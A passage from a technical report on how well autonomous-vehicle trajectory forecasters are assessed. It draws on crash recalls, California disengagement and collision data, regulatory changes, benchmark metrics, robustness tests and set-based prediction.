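The 2026 recall by Avride, which tests automated cars with a human operator on board, leaves even more questions unanswered. NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride in May, based on 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin (*ODI Resume*, 2026). NHTSA staff watched videos in which the cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles or directly into them, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and struck stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. They wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

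In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Zoox used similar wording about a prediction of another driver's movement, but Avride used it about a manoeuvre by its own car. Avride's explanation would fit a car moving into an occupied lane because it did not detect the other vehicle, because it expected the other driver to make room, or because its planner accepted too small a gap.

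Avride's remedy only slightly narrows the possible causes. The company restricted its cars' sideways movements and blocked lane changes whenever the software identifies a potential conflict, which looks like a change to the planner or a safety layer. But identifying a potential conflict with a moving vehicle requires some forecast of its movement, and Avride did not say whether it had improved that forecast.

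The collisions with stationary objects are slightly more informative. An object that doesn't move is trivial to forecast, so at least some of the crashes that NHTSA listed were probably failures of detection or planning. These collisions don't establish what caused the lane-change crashes, which are the ones the recall addresses. In its summary of the recall, NHTSA (2026) warned that the cars may change lanes, merge or veer without yielding, but did not give a cause. A dataset of forecasting failures should therefore list the cause of the Avride crashes as unknown.

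### The cases compared

In the table, the last column gives the vehicle's response first and then any stated remedy.

| Case | Forecast | Actual behaviour | Response and stated remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and the bus, 2016 | The bus would slow down | It kept going at 15 mph | Pulled out at 2 mph; the test driver also expected the bus to yield |
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Repeatedly stationary or travelling along the next lane | The pedestrian walked across the road | Suppressed braking for 1 s, then planned a gradual slowdown. Uber kept tracking history across label changes and revised the braking logic |
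| Cruise, June 2022 | The oncoming car would turn right | It left the turn lane and went straight on | Braked hard during a left turn. Cruise issued an update that included better forecasting |
| Cruise and the articulated bus, March 2023 | The bus would keep moving forward | It slowed down | Braked too late. Cruise issued a software update |
| Waymo and the towed pickup, December 2023 | Wrong, but not published | The pickup moved along at an angle, partly in the travel lane | Two cars struck it minutes apart. Waymo issued a software update |
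| Zoox, April 2025 | The car in the driveway would enter the lane | It stopped | Slowed and steered right, then braked hard too late. Zoox issued a software update |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | No fault established | A hidden child ran into the road | Braked from 17 to under 6 mph. The investigation was open in March 2026 |
| Avride, recall of August 2026 | Not published | Other vehicles were close by in the next lane | Moved sideways without yielding. Avride restricted lane changes and other sideways movements |

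## What disengagement and collision reports can show

Investigators have explained only a few crashes in this much detail. For a larger sample, researchers have mostly used California's disengagement reports, which list thousands of events a year in which a test vehicle left automated mode or a human took over. A federal study of these reports found that wrong forecasts were the most common cause, at 24%. Almost all of those cases came from one company, so the figure is a poor guide to how often forecasts fail at other companies.

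### What companies had to report

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report their disengagements once a year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the two main criteria in the legal definition: the vehicle detected a failure of its own technology, or safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. The second criterion left a lot to the company's judgement.

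Each report to the DMV had a field for the facts behind the disengagement, but the DMV supplied no list of causes. Companies filled the field with anything from a phrase to several sentences. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) reports that safety drivers provided these descriptions using prompts from their employers. The prompts varied widely between companies, and some changed from one year to the next. A safety driver can see that the car isn't slowing for a cyclist, but can't tell from that alone whether the software missed the cyclist, expected the cyclist to stop, or planned badly around a correct forecast.

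Companies also differed in which takeovers they reported. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out events where the simulation showed no harm. Suppose two companies run identical cars, and drivers take over 100 times in each fleet over the same distance. If simulation shows no harm in 95 of those events, a company using Waymo's rule reports five, while the other may report all 100. The simulation also has to assume how the other road user would have moved. If that assumption comes from the forecaster under test, the simulation can exclude exactly the events in which the forecaster was wrong.

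The California DMV describes these figures as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the February release that accompanied the latest annual reports. The release reports more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. Nearly half of them, 4.192 million by the California State Assembly's figures, were driverless, with no test driver on board to notice a bad forecast. Companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service.

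### The 24% figure

Khan and colleagues, working for the US Department of Transportation, analysed all 8,216 disengagement reports for 2022 and all 6,562 for 2023. Human drivers initiated 89% of the disengagements in 2022 and 84% in 2023, some purely out of caution.

The researchers first found the distinct descriptions, 238 in 2022 and 304 in 2023, equal to about 4% of the number of reports. They read each description, assigned it to one of seven categories, and counted how many reports used the same text. The categories are localisation, perception, prediction, planning, control, system (hardware and software faults) and factors outside the automated driving system. Prediction contains a single cause, a wrong estimate of another road user's behaviour or path, which this report counts as a wrong forecast. It accounted for 19% of reports with a known cause in 2022 and 31% in 2023. Over both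 years it accounted for 24%, compared with 21% for planning and 17% each for perception and system.

Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Khan and colleagues also give the share of Apple's reports that they coded as prediction, so it is possible to estimate what remains without Apple:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports with a known cause | 8,151 | 6,466 |
| Coded as prediction | 1,534 (19%) | 1,980 (31%) |
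| Apple's reports | 5,982 | 3,194 |
| Apple's reports coded as prediction | about 1,496 (25%) | about 1,916 (60%) |
| Other companies' reports coded as prediction | about 38 of 2,169 (2%) | about 64 of 3,272 (2%) |

Apple thus accounted for about 97% of the prediction cases in both years. Because the published percentages are rounded, the 2022 figure for the other companies could be from 0.4% to 3%, which is still well below 24%.

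Zoox's reports offer only weak independent support because there are so few of them. Prediction was the coded cause in 11 of 21 reports in 2022 (52%) and two of four in 2023 (50%), and the 95% confidence interval for two out of four runs from 7% to 93%. By contrast, perception and control together made up 99% of Waymo's 2022 reports, which leaves almost nothing for prediction. Waymo's later recall over the towed pickup shows that its forecaster could still be wrong in ways these reports did not reveal.

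Even Apple's thousands of reports provide limited evidence, because they reuse a few descriptions. In the study's charts, Apple accounts for 4.6% of the distinct descriptions in 2022 and 3.0% in 2023, or about 11 texts for 5,982 reports and nine for 3,194. The 60% figure therefore depends on how the researchers read a handful of stock sentences. If each distinct text is counted once, prediction's share falls to 10% in 2022 and 11% in 2023. That isn't a better estimate of how often forecasts fail, because it gives the most weight to the company that varies its wording most, which in 2023 was Bosch, with 45% of the distinct texts.

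### Where one category ends and the next begins

The rise from 19% to 31% may not mean that forecasts got worse. In 2022, Khan and colleagues coded 1,003 reports as a failure to yield to another road user, which they count under planning. In 2023 they coded only 73 that way. A car can fail to yield because it expects the other driver to slow down, as Google's Lexus did with the bus, so the two labels can describe the same event. Added together, they give

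$$\frac{1534+1003}{8151}\approx 31\%\quad\text{in 2022},\qquad \frac{1980+73}{6466}\approx 32\%\quad\text{in 2023}.$$

This near match could be a coincidence. But more than half of the 2022 failures to yield must have come from Apple, because the other companies together had too few planning reports to account for half of them. Apple's planning share then fell from 32% to 8% while its prediction share rose. A change in Apple's stock wording would explain all of this, but so would a real change in the software or the test routes, and we can't tell from the reports which it was.

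The boundary between forecasting errors and outside factors is just as unclear. Khan and colleagues count illegal manoeuvres and poor behaviour by other road users as outside factors, but a safety filter's forecast should allow for behaviour such as running a red light. Whether such an event counts as a forecasting error may depend on whether the safety driver wrote about the other car or about the software.

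Khan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could label the reports. Given examples from 2022, Google's Gemini Pro matched the human labels on 95% of the 2023 reports, but on only 74% to 78% of the distinct texts. The first figure is higher mostly because the reports repeat the same sentences. Where the model and the researchers disagreed, the descriptions are so short that it is hard to know which was right.

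### A field test with access to the logs

Researchers in Munich had much better evidence to work from. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a converted Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source driving system, for 236 km on city streets, rural roads and a highway. They recorded the main inputs and outputs of each software module. After the drives, an expert annotator reviewed each of the 30 disengagements, traced the chain of causes and assigned a primary one:

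| Primary cause | Disengagements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | Eight losses of an object already tracked, four misread traffic lights |
| Planning | 8 | Six deadlocks behind stationary vehicles, two late reactions to vehicles hidden from view |
| Human | 6 | The safety driver took over although the system was operating safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | The connection between software and vehicle failed |
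| Localisation | 1 | The estimated position drifted by about 2 m |

None of the 30 events is described as a wrong forecast for a road user that the software was tracking. If the 24% share from California applied here, about seven would be expected. But with only 30 events, the true share on this route could be around 10%. Data from one van on one 9.9 km route are also weak evidence about other systems.

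Seegert and colleagues had no separate category for forecasting failures, but some of their cases resemble them. In one, the software lost track of a bus directly ahead and the planner accelerated into the space the bus still occupied. The six deadlocks happened because the planner could not tell a car waiting in a queue from one parked in the lane, which partly requires predicting what the stopped car will do next. In the two hidden-vehicle cases, the software made no allowance for traffic it couldn't see. Forecasting failures could therefore account for anywhere from none of the 30 cases to 16, depending on how many of the eight lost-object cases, six deadlocks and two hidden-vehicle cases are counted.

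The narrow count, which includes only failures of the forecasting module, is more useful for deciding what to repair, because no forecaster can predict the path of a bus that the perception system has lost track of. The broad count, which includes wrong forecasts from any cause, is closer to the set of errors a safety filter has to handle. A company that logs its own disengagements should record both which module failed and whether the forecast available to the filter was wrong.

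The logs also revealed the six unnecessary takeovers, five of which happened as the van approached an object it had already detected. In a written account, a driver could easily have described these as failures to react. Using the logs still required some judgement, since the annotator had to decide what the van would have done without the takeover, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that their severity ratings are subjective.

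### What collision reports leave out

Unlike a disengagement, a collision can't be dismissed as excessive caution. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract data from 970 California collision reports dated from October 2014 to March 2026. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped automated vehicle were the largest group, with 266 reports (27%), followed by conflicts with crossing traffic at junctions, with 180 (19%), and lane-change or merging conflicts, with 156 (16%).

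The reports captured the broad scenario far more reliably than the details of the interaction, with average scores of 0.97 for broad context and 0.48 for fine detail. Alam and colleagues suggest that many of the collisions happened where prediction, coordination and road users' expectations are hard to align. That is plausible, but they infer it from the type of scenario, which, as with Avride's lane-change crashes, doesn't show whether detection, forecasting or planning failed.

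Rear-end collisions are especially hard to interpret. The driver behind may have been inattentive, or the automated vehicle may have stopped for a conflict that was never going to happen. The California State Assembly notes that NHTSA investigated Cruise for inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions. The safety filter may have caused such a crash by intervening unnecessarily, but the report will show only that one car stopped and another hit it.

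Collision data is better suited to comparing overall crash rates, though it has gaps there too. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers, but concluded that the federal monitoring system needs improvement. California now requires its collision reports in the same federal format.

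### The rules that replaced disengagement reports

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and abolished disengagement reporting. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), it argues that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and do not give meaningful insight into safety. The six needless takeovers in Munich lend that some support. Companies must now report mileage and collisions, along with three kinds of event that California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines for test vehicles:

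| Event | When a company must report it | What it must give about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably | One or more of nine categories, with a plain-language description |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | No cause; only the circumstances and how the vehicle was moved |
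| Hard braking | The vehicle loses at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | The type of object, its distance and the closing speed |

These duties start 120 days after the rules take effect. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some provisions applied immediately and others would follow. If the rules took effect on the day they were adopted, the new reporting began on 26 August 2026.

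Forecast errors will probably be harder to identify under these rules, because a forecaster that runs normally but predicts a wrong path has not obviously malfunctioned. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of more than 2,500 California reports that attributed 69% of disengagements to software or sensors that were not good enough for the situation, and only 14% to faults. The new definition includes cases where driving performance is "degraded or inhibited", so a company could read it broadly. A narrow reading would exclude most forecasting errors, as well as early, precautionary takeovers by drivers who see a wrong forecast developing.

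None of the nine categories is forecasting, so a company that does report such an event could file it under software or under "actions of other road users". The second choice would make a forecasting error look like somebody else's mistake. One helpful change is that companies must report every qualifying failure whatever their simulations predict, so they can no longer use simulations to leave events out, as Waymo did.

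The braking reports are more promising, because they contain measurements. Take the car from the kerb example, travelling at 12 m/s on a road with a 35 mph limit. If it starts braking when the pedestrian is 8 m away, then even with no brake delay it would need

$$\frac{12^2}{2\times 8}=9\ \text{m/s}^2$$

to stop in time, well above the 6 m/s² its brakes provide. An assessor could search the reports for such cases and find vehicles that reacted too late. The data would not reveal whether the forecast was late or the pedestrian had been hidden, as the child in Santa Monica was.

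Unneeded braking is harder to recognise. Suppose the car brakes at the last safe moment, when it is 15.6 m from the pedestrian and closing at 12 m/s. The company reports the distance, the closing speed and the presence of a vulnerable road user, and these entries are the same whether the pedestrian then walks into the road or stays on the kerb. The DMV originally proposed requiring a full description of the factors behind each braking event, which might have distinguished these cases, but dropped the requirement because companies would have had to compile the descriptions by hand.

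The 35 mph threshold also excludes many of the streets where cars encounter pedestrians. The DMV chose it because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, but that reasoning fits rear-end crashes better than collisions with pedestrians. The braking-report requirement applies during testing, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants for a deployment permit to submit the previous 12 months of reports. After deployment, companies must still report system failures and immobilisations, but not hard braking, according to the California State Assembly.

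No reporting threshold would capture the most dangerous error, in which the filter does nothing because the forecast wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay put. There is then no braking event to report, and if the pedestrian steps back in time, the public record will not show the mistake.

The DMV can ask for more information after a collision or system failure. Its examples of what it may request include speeds, distances, braking and steering commands, and camera footage showing what the system was tracking. The forecast isn't among them, but the list is open-ended, so the DMV could request it too. NHTSA requested Waymo's forecast after the Santa Monica crash.

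## Testing a forecaster on rare behaviour

An assessor with access to the forecaster can test it without waiting for a crash or a braking report, by running it on recorded traffic and comparing each forecast with what the road user did next. The usual scores are averages, though, so they can hide the rare errors that matter most to a safety filter.

### What the standard scores measure

Let $\hat p_t$ be the forecast position at step $t$, $p_t$ the true position and $T$ the last step. The two most common scores, average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE), are

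$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat p_t-p_t\|,\qquad \text{FDE}=\|\hat p_T-p_T\|.$$

Many forecasters give several possible paths, often six. Benchmarks report minADE and minFDE, which score only the path closest to the one actually taken. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) defines a third score, the miss rate, as the percentage of cases in which no path ends within a set distance of the true final position.

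Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts of where a pedestrian will be in 3 s. In 99 of them it is off by 0.3 m. In the last it predicts that the pedestrian will stay on the kerb, but they walk into the road at 2 m/s, so it is off by 6 m. Its average FDE is

$$\frac{99\times0.3+6}{100}=0.357\ \text{m}.$$

A second forecaster that is always off by 0.4 m has a worse average error but is clearly better for a safety filter. With a threshold of 2 m, the miss rate is 1% for the first forecaster and zero for the second, but it doesn't show whether the missed pedestrian was near the car's path.

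Scores such as minFDE, which count only the predicted path that ends closest to the pedestrian's true position, can hide the same failure. Suppose a forecast gives six paths for a pedestrian. Five stay on the kerb, and the sixth, with a probability of 1%, leads into the road. If the pedestrian follows the sixth path, minFDE is close to zero and the benchmark records no miss, but a filter that tolerates a 5% risk of collision would have let the car drive on. An assessor should therefore score the forecast in the form that the filter uses.

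### Scenes selected for danger

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) scored about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and withheld the most dangerous 20% from training. The score combines measures such as speed, acceleration and time to collision. Drivers usually avert danger before it shows in these measures, so *SafeShift* also calculated what would have happened if a road user had carried on along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might. A scene in which a driver avoided danger by braking early for a cyclist can therefore score high.

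MTR, then the top forecaster on the dataset's leaderboard, had almost the same displacement errors on the dangerous scenes as on ordinary ones. Its ADE rose from 0.72 m to 0.74 m, and its FDE stayed at 1.59 m. But the rate at which its forecast paths collided with other road users' recorded paths rose from 0.044 to 0.100. A much cruder forecaster, with an ADE of 2.13 m on the dangerous scenes, had a nearly identical collision rate of 0.099.

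Some of this rise comes from the scenes themselves, since even the recorded paths overlapped more often there (0.017 against 0.005). If we subtract those overlaps, MTR's rate still roughly doubles, from 0.039 to 0.083. A forecast that runs through another car may also make a filter brake unnecessarily rather than miss a danger. The result mainly suggests that ADE is a poor measure of how well a forecaster captures interactions. When Stoler and colleagues retrained MTR to avoid such collisions, the rate fell by 14% but ADE rose to 0.89 m, so a team that chose its forecaster by ADE would have rejected the retrained model.

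Newer forecasters still do worse on scenes of this kind. *LongComp* (2025) tested a leading model on combinations of safety-relevant circumstances withheld from training, and its performance dropped by 5.0% in one version of the test and 14.7% in a more open one. Changes to the model reduced these drops to 2.8% and 11.5%. *SAIL* (2026) reports a minFDE of 1.50 m at 6 s on the riskiest 1% of trajectories in nuScenes, 9.1% lower than that of the model it was compared with. However, minFDE measures the error of only the best predicted path, which a filter can't identify in advance.

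### Removing road users who should not matter

Tests on dangerous scenes show that errors grow, but not why. Another kind of test takes a recorded scene, changes one detail that should make no difference, and runs the forecaster again.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked five people to watch each scene and mark every road user who influenced the recording vehicle. The researchers then deleted every road user whom none of the five had marked, on average 87% of those present, and reran the forecasters to predict where the recording vehicle would go.

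For one model, MultiPath++, average minADE rose only slightly, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, mostly because the error fell in 43% of scenes and offset increases elsewhere. The average size of the change, in either direction, was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the models, it was between 25% and 38% of the original error. Most scenes changed by 0.1 m or less, but a few changed by more than 1 m and some by as much as 8 m. The researchers suspect that the models partly infer where the road is from parked cars, even though they also receive a map. The test covers only forecasts of the recording vehicle's own path, not of the people around it, which limits its relevance here.

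Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, built a follow-up test from the same labels. They withheld the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, deleted those road users, and tested four forecasters on the edited scenes after training them on the rest. The average miss rate rose from 42% to 55%, whereas with a random split it stayed at about 42%. Wayformer and SceneTransformer, which Roelofs and colleagues had also tested, had miss rates of 54% and 66%. The starting rate was probably high partly because the training set was small, taken from about 45,000 scenes. The withheld scenes were also more crowded before the deletions, so the deletions may not explain the whole rise.

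Jost and colleagues measured how much each surrounding road user helped or harmed the forecasts of several recent models. A few helped, but many made the forecasts worse. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the models did only slightly better than if they had ignored everyone else. Which road users helped also varied between training runs of the same model, so an assessor should repeat this test after every retraining, even if the design has not changed.

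### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, changed the map while leaving the traffic in place. They took scenes from Argoverse, a dataset recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami, and added a bend, a double bend or a ripple to the road ahead. They slowed the vehicle down if the new bend was too tight for its speed. For each scene, they tried many variations and kept the one that sent the forecast furthest off the road.

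| Forecaster | Scenes with an off-road forecast, original roads | Same scenes, altered roads |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that a vehicle could follow the altered roads and that a simple rule could predict its path. The 66% is not an estimate of how often LaneGCN fails on winding roads, since the search kept only the worst variation of each scene. The forecast also left the road at real locations in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico, which the researchers found by searching street maps for places similar to the altered scenes.

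Retraining on altered scenes cut LaneGCN's figure from 66% to 46%. Its ADE on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 m, so the standard score did not reflect the improvement. The weakness persisted in late 2024, when *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reported that on the same kind of altered road, Wayformer's off-road measure rose from 0.68 to 4.16 on Argoverse 2 and from 2.73 to 8.89 on nuScenes. Navarro and colleagues have since added a test that withholds groups of real maps whose layouts differ most from the rest, instead of using invented roads.

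### Small changes to a vehicle's past path

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested forecasters by altering the input they depend on most, the path a vehicle has just driven. A program searched for the changes that produced the largest forecast error, moving each past position by up to 1 m while keeping speed and acceleration within the range of recorded traffic. Across three forecasters and three datasets, average displacement error (ADE) rose by a mean of 167% and final displacement error (FDE) by 150%. On Apolloscape, one of the datasets, ADE rose by 239% with the 1 m limit and by 86% with a 0.2 m limit.

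In one case, a car was driving straight on beside the automated vehicle, and they shifted the car's past path by at most 0.5 m. The forecast moved 1.27 m sideways, as though the car were changing lanes. Under the planning rules of Apollo, an open-source driving system, the automated vehicle would have braked at 12 m/s², twice the maximum braking in the kerb example. This braking would have been unnecessary and carried a real risk of a rear-end crash.

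The test is more useful for finding bad cases that could physically occur than for describing ordinary traffic. Hardly anyone will drive a path that a computer designed to confuse a forecaster, and a random wobble of the same size would usually harm the forecast less. The test also ranks forecasters differently from the standard scores. Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the three on unaltered paths, but on two of the datasets it was not the most accurate under attack. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise found that models with similarly low errors on clean data differed in their sensitivity to tampered input.

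The problem persists in current forecasters, although the defences have improved. In *STEP* (2025), three of four forecasters were sensitive even to small changes, but all three deteriorated less when trained on a larger and more varied dataset. Navarro and colleagues also tested two of the three, Autobot and Wayformer. The 2022 defences reduced error under attack by 26% but raised error in normal use by 11%. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, made forecasts more robust without losing normal accuracy by running the forecaster on randomly disturbed copies of the input and combining the results. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, use the same idea to certify how large a disturbance a pedestrian forecaster can withstand. The certificate covers only errors in the measured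 past, so it offers no protection when a pedestrian changes their mind, even if their past movement was measured perfectly.

### Accuracy on recordings and safety in use

All these tests score forecasts against recordings, in which other road users reacted to the path the recording vehicle drove. When a forecaster is in use, its forecasts influence what the vehicle does, and other road users respond to that.

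In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) connected eight forecasters to two planners in a traffic simulator and rated the driving on safety, speed and comfort combined. ADE on recorded data had no significant correlation with that rating, and with the more sophisticated planner, less accurate forecasters tended to produce better driving. ADE measured during the simulated drives matched the rating much more closely. The researchers attribute 77% of the original mismatch for one planner, and 70% for the other, to the difference between measuring ADE on recorded data and measuring it during the simulated drives.

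With only eight forecasters, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the first result doesn't prove that accuracy on recordings is irrelevant. The contrast between the two ways of measuring is better evidence because both used the same forecasters and planners.

Computing time explains part of the remainder. When the simulator ran in real time, a forecaster that assumes constant velocity scored 0.753, and the learned forecaster LaneGCN, which takes 24 times as long to run, scored 0.637. With the simulator slowed about thirtyfold, they scored 0.761 and 0.742. A forecaster may therefore do worse in the vehicle than in a test without a time limit.

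### Which errors changed the decision

Most forecast errors do no harm, since a wrong forecast for a car 80 m behind rarely affects anything. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, propose finding the harmful ones through regret, which is the difference between how well the vehicle could have done, knowing what the other road users were going to do, and how well it did:

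$$\text{regret}=\max_a R(a,\text{actual})-R(a_{\text{taken}},\text{actual}).$$

Here $R$ is the planner's own reward for action $a$, given what the others actually did. Suppose the car near the kerb has two options, to drive on or to brake. Driving on without incident earns 0, braking costs 1 and hitting the pedestrian costs 10. In each row below, the forecast is wrong by 6 m after 3 s:

| Forecast | What the pedestrian did | Car's action | Regret | Regret on a 0 to 1 scale |
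|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | Walked 6 m along the pavement | Drove on | 0 | 0 |
| Stays put | Walked 6 m into the road | Drove on | −1 − (−10) = 9 | 1.00 |
| Walks 6 m into the road | Stayed put | Braked | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 0.46 |

FDE is 6 m in every row, but regret separates the harmless error from the collision and from the unneeded braking.

The last column uses a version of regret that Nakamura and colleagues introduced because rewards are hard to compare between situations. It turns each reward into a probability proportional to $e^{R}$ and subtracts the probability of the action taken from that of the best action. For the unneeded braking, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, which gives 0.46. In their example, a car changed lanes and crashed after its forecaster predicted that a stopped truck would pull away. The crash scored about the same as a needless swerve at a junction under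 plain regret (11.4 against 11.7), but clearly worse under the new version (0.56 against 0.34). However, the new version cannot exceed 1. In the table, a collision with a penalty of 100 instead of 10 would also score 1.00, so an assessor who wants to rank failures by severity needs plain regret as well.

They tested the method on 96 simulated scenes. Only about 35% of the 20 scenes with the highest ADE were also among the 20 with the highest regret. Two random selections of 20 would overlap by 21% on average, so ADE was only slightly better than chance at finding high-regret scenes. Retraining on the 20 high-regret scenes from a pool of 76 cut the collision cost in high-regret test scenes by 65%, compared with 33% for retraining on 20 random scenes. But there were only three high-regret test scenes, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

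Regret also depends on how the situation turned out. If the pedestrian steps off the kerb and jumps back in time, driving on was the best action in hindsight, so regret is zero even though the filter ignored a serious danger. An assessor can account for this by using the approach of Stoler and colleagues, which considers what would have happened if nobody had taken evasive action, and recalculating regret with the pedestrian continuing into the road.

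### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

No test set covers every situation, so it would help if the vehicle could detect in use that a scene is unlike the forecaster's training data. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) does this without altering the forecaster, by adding a second output stage that takes the first half of the path a road user has already travelled and forecasts the second half. Because the vehicle has already observed the second half, it can calculate the error at once. The warning score is the size of the error's gradient, which measures how strongly the error would change if the values entering the network's last layer changed slightly.

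They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Gradient score | Best earlier or competing method |
|---|---|---|
| New cities and weather (Shifts dataset) | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Turns or high speeds withheld from training (Argoverse) | 70.3% to 79.2% | 55.2% to 70.8% |
| Simulated crashes, one second ahead | 95.8% to 99.9% | 67.9% to 99.9% |

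An AUROC of 71% is a clear improvement but still makes for a weak alarm. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar scenes catches only about 19% of unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of 96%, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate catches about 80%.

The crash figures come from a simple simulator. With one second's notice at 12 m/s, the car in the kerb example is 12 m from the collision and needs 15.6 m to stop, so it would still hit a stationary obstacle at 6.6 m/s.

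A more basic problem appeared on Argoverse, where unfamiliar scenes often scored lower than familiar ones and results varied between runs. The researchers attribute this to unstable training after removing so much of the data. An alarm set for high scores would miss such scenes, and without examples of the unfamiliar behaviour, an engineer can't know whether to watch for high or low scores. The calculation takes only 3 to 4 ms, so a filter could run it every cycle and become more cautious when the score is abnormal, but it couldn't rely on the score alone for protection.

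### The order of testing

An assessor can start with the cheapest tests, because a bad result there makes the later ones unnecessary:

| Step | Test | What a good result licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss rate and largest errors on ordinary recordings, separately for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles | Further testing, and nothing on the road |
| 2 | Dangerous scenes and road layouts withheld from training | A claim about the error rate in scenes of the same kind |
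| 3 | Deleted road users, altered roads and shifted past paths | A statement that this search, with these limits, found no failure |
| 4 | Simulated driving with the real planner, filter and computing time, ranked by regret | A claim about this software version in these encounters |
| 5 | The detector for unfamiliar scenes, on behaviour that its designers did not choose | Its use as an extra warning, with known rates of false and missed alarms |

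Step 2 requires the developer's cooperation, since only someone who controls the training data can withhold scenes from it. An outside assessor can record new scenes instead. In step 3, even a single improbable failure is useful, because it gives the engineer a specific case to run through the filter. Step 4 should include runs with the filter switched off, to show which collisions the filter prevents and which it causes.

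The number of scenes limits how strong the claim in step 2 can be. If a forecaster makes no dangerous error in $n$ independent scenes, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 3,000 pedestrians at the kerb, that limit is one in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that passes thousands of pedestrians a day would soon encounter a dangerous error. Passing all five steps therefore does not justify letting the filter ignore a movement just because the forecaster gives it a low probability.

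## Replacing likely paths with everything a road user could do

A filter that uses set-based forecasts still depends on assumptions about people. But an engineer has to write those assumptions down as limits, so an assessor can dispute them and check them against recorded traffic.

### Building the set

Althoff and Magdici (2016), in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, describe a method that works on any road layout. Take another car, travelling at 12 m/s, that can speed up, brake or swerve at no more than 8 m/s². If its driver did nothing, it would be $12t$ metres ahead after $t$ seconds. Acceleration can shift it from that point by at most

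$$r(t)=\tfrac12 a_{\max}t^2=4t^2,$$

so its centre lies within a circle of radius 4 m after 1 s and 16 m after 2 s.

A second calculation works out how far the car could get along its lane. It leaves out the forces needed for steering and lets the car be anywhere across the lane. In bends it measures along the inner edge, the shortest possible route. If the limit is 50 km/h and the engineer allows 20% speeding, the car can be at most 32 m ahead after 2 s, compared with 40 m in the circle. Reversing is forbidden, so the car can be no nearer than 9 m, where it would come to rest under full braking. The forecast is the overlap of both results with the road:

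$$O(t)=O_1(t)\cap O_2(t)\cap O_{\text{road}}.$$

After 2 s, the car's centre may therefore be anywhere from 9 to 32 m ahead, in any lane it is allowed to use. The software enlarges this set of positions to account for the car's length and width and the measurement error. It computes the set for whole time intervals, because checking only single moments could miss a collision between them.

The overlap is safe to use because each calculation allows more than a real car could do, so the car's true position lies inside both results and therefore inside their overlap. If the engineer forgets a traffic rule, the set becomes larger and the filter more cautious. But a limit that is too tight shrinks the set and makes the filter less cautious, and even one such error can exclude the car's true position from the overlap.

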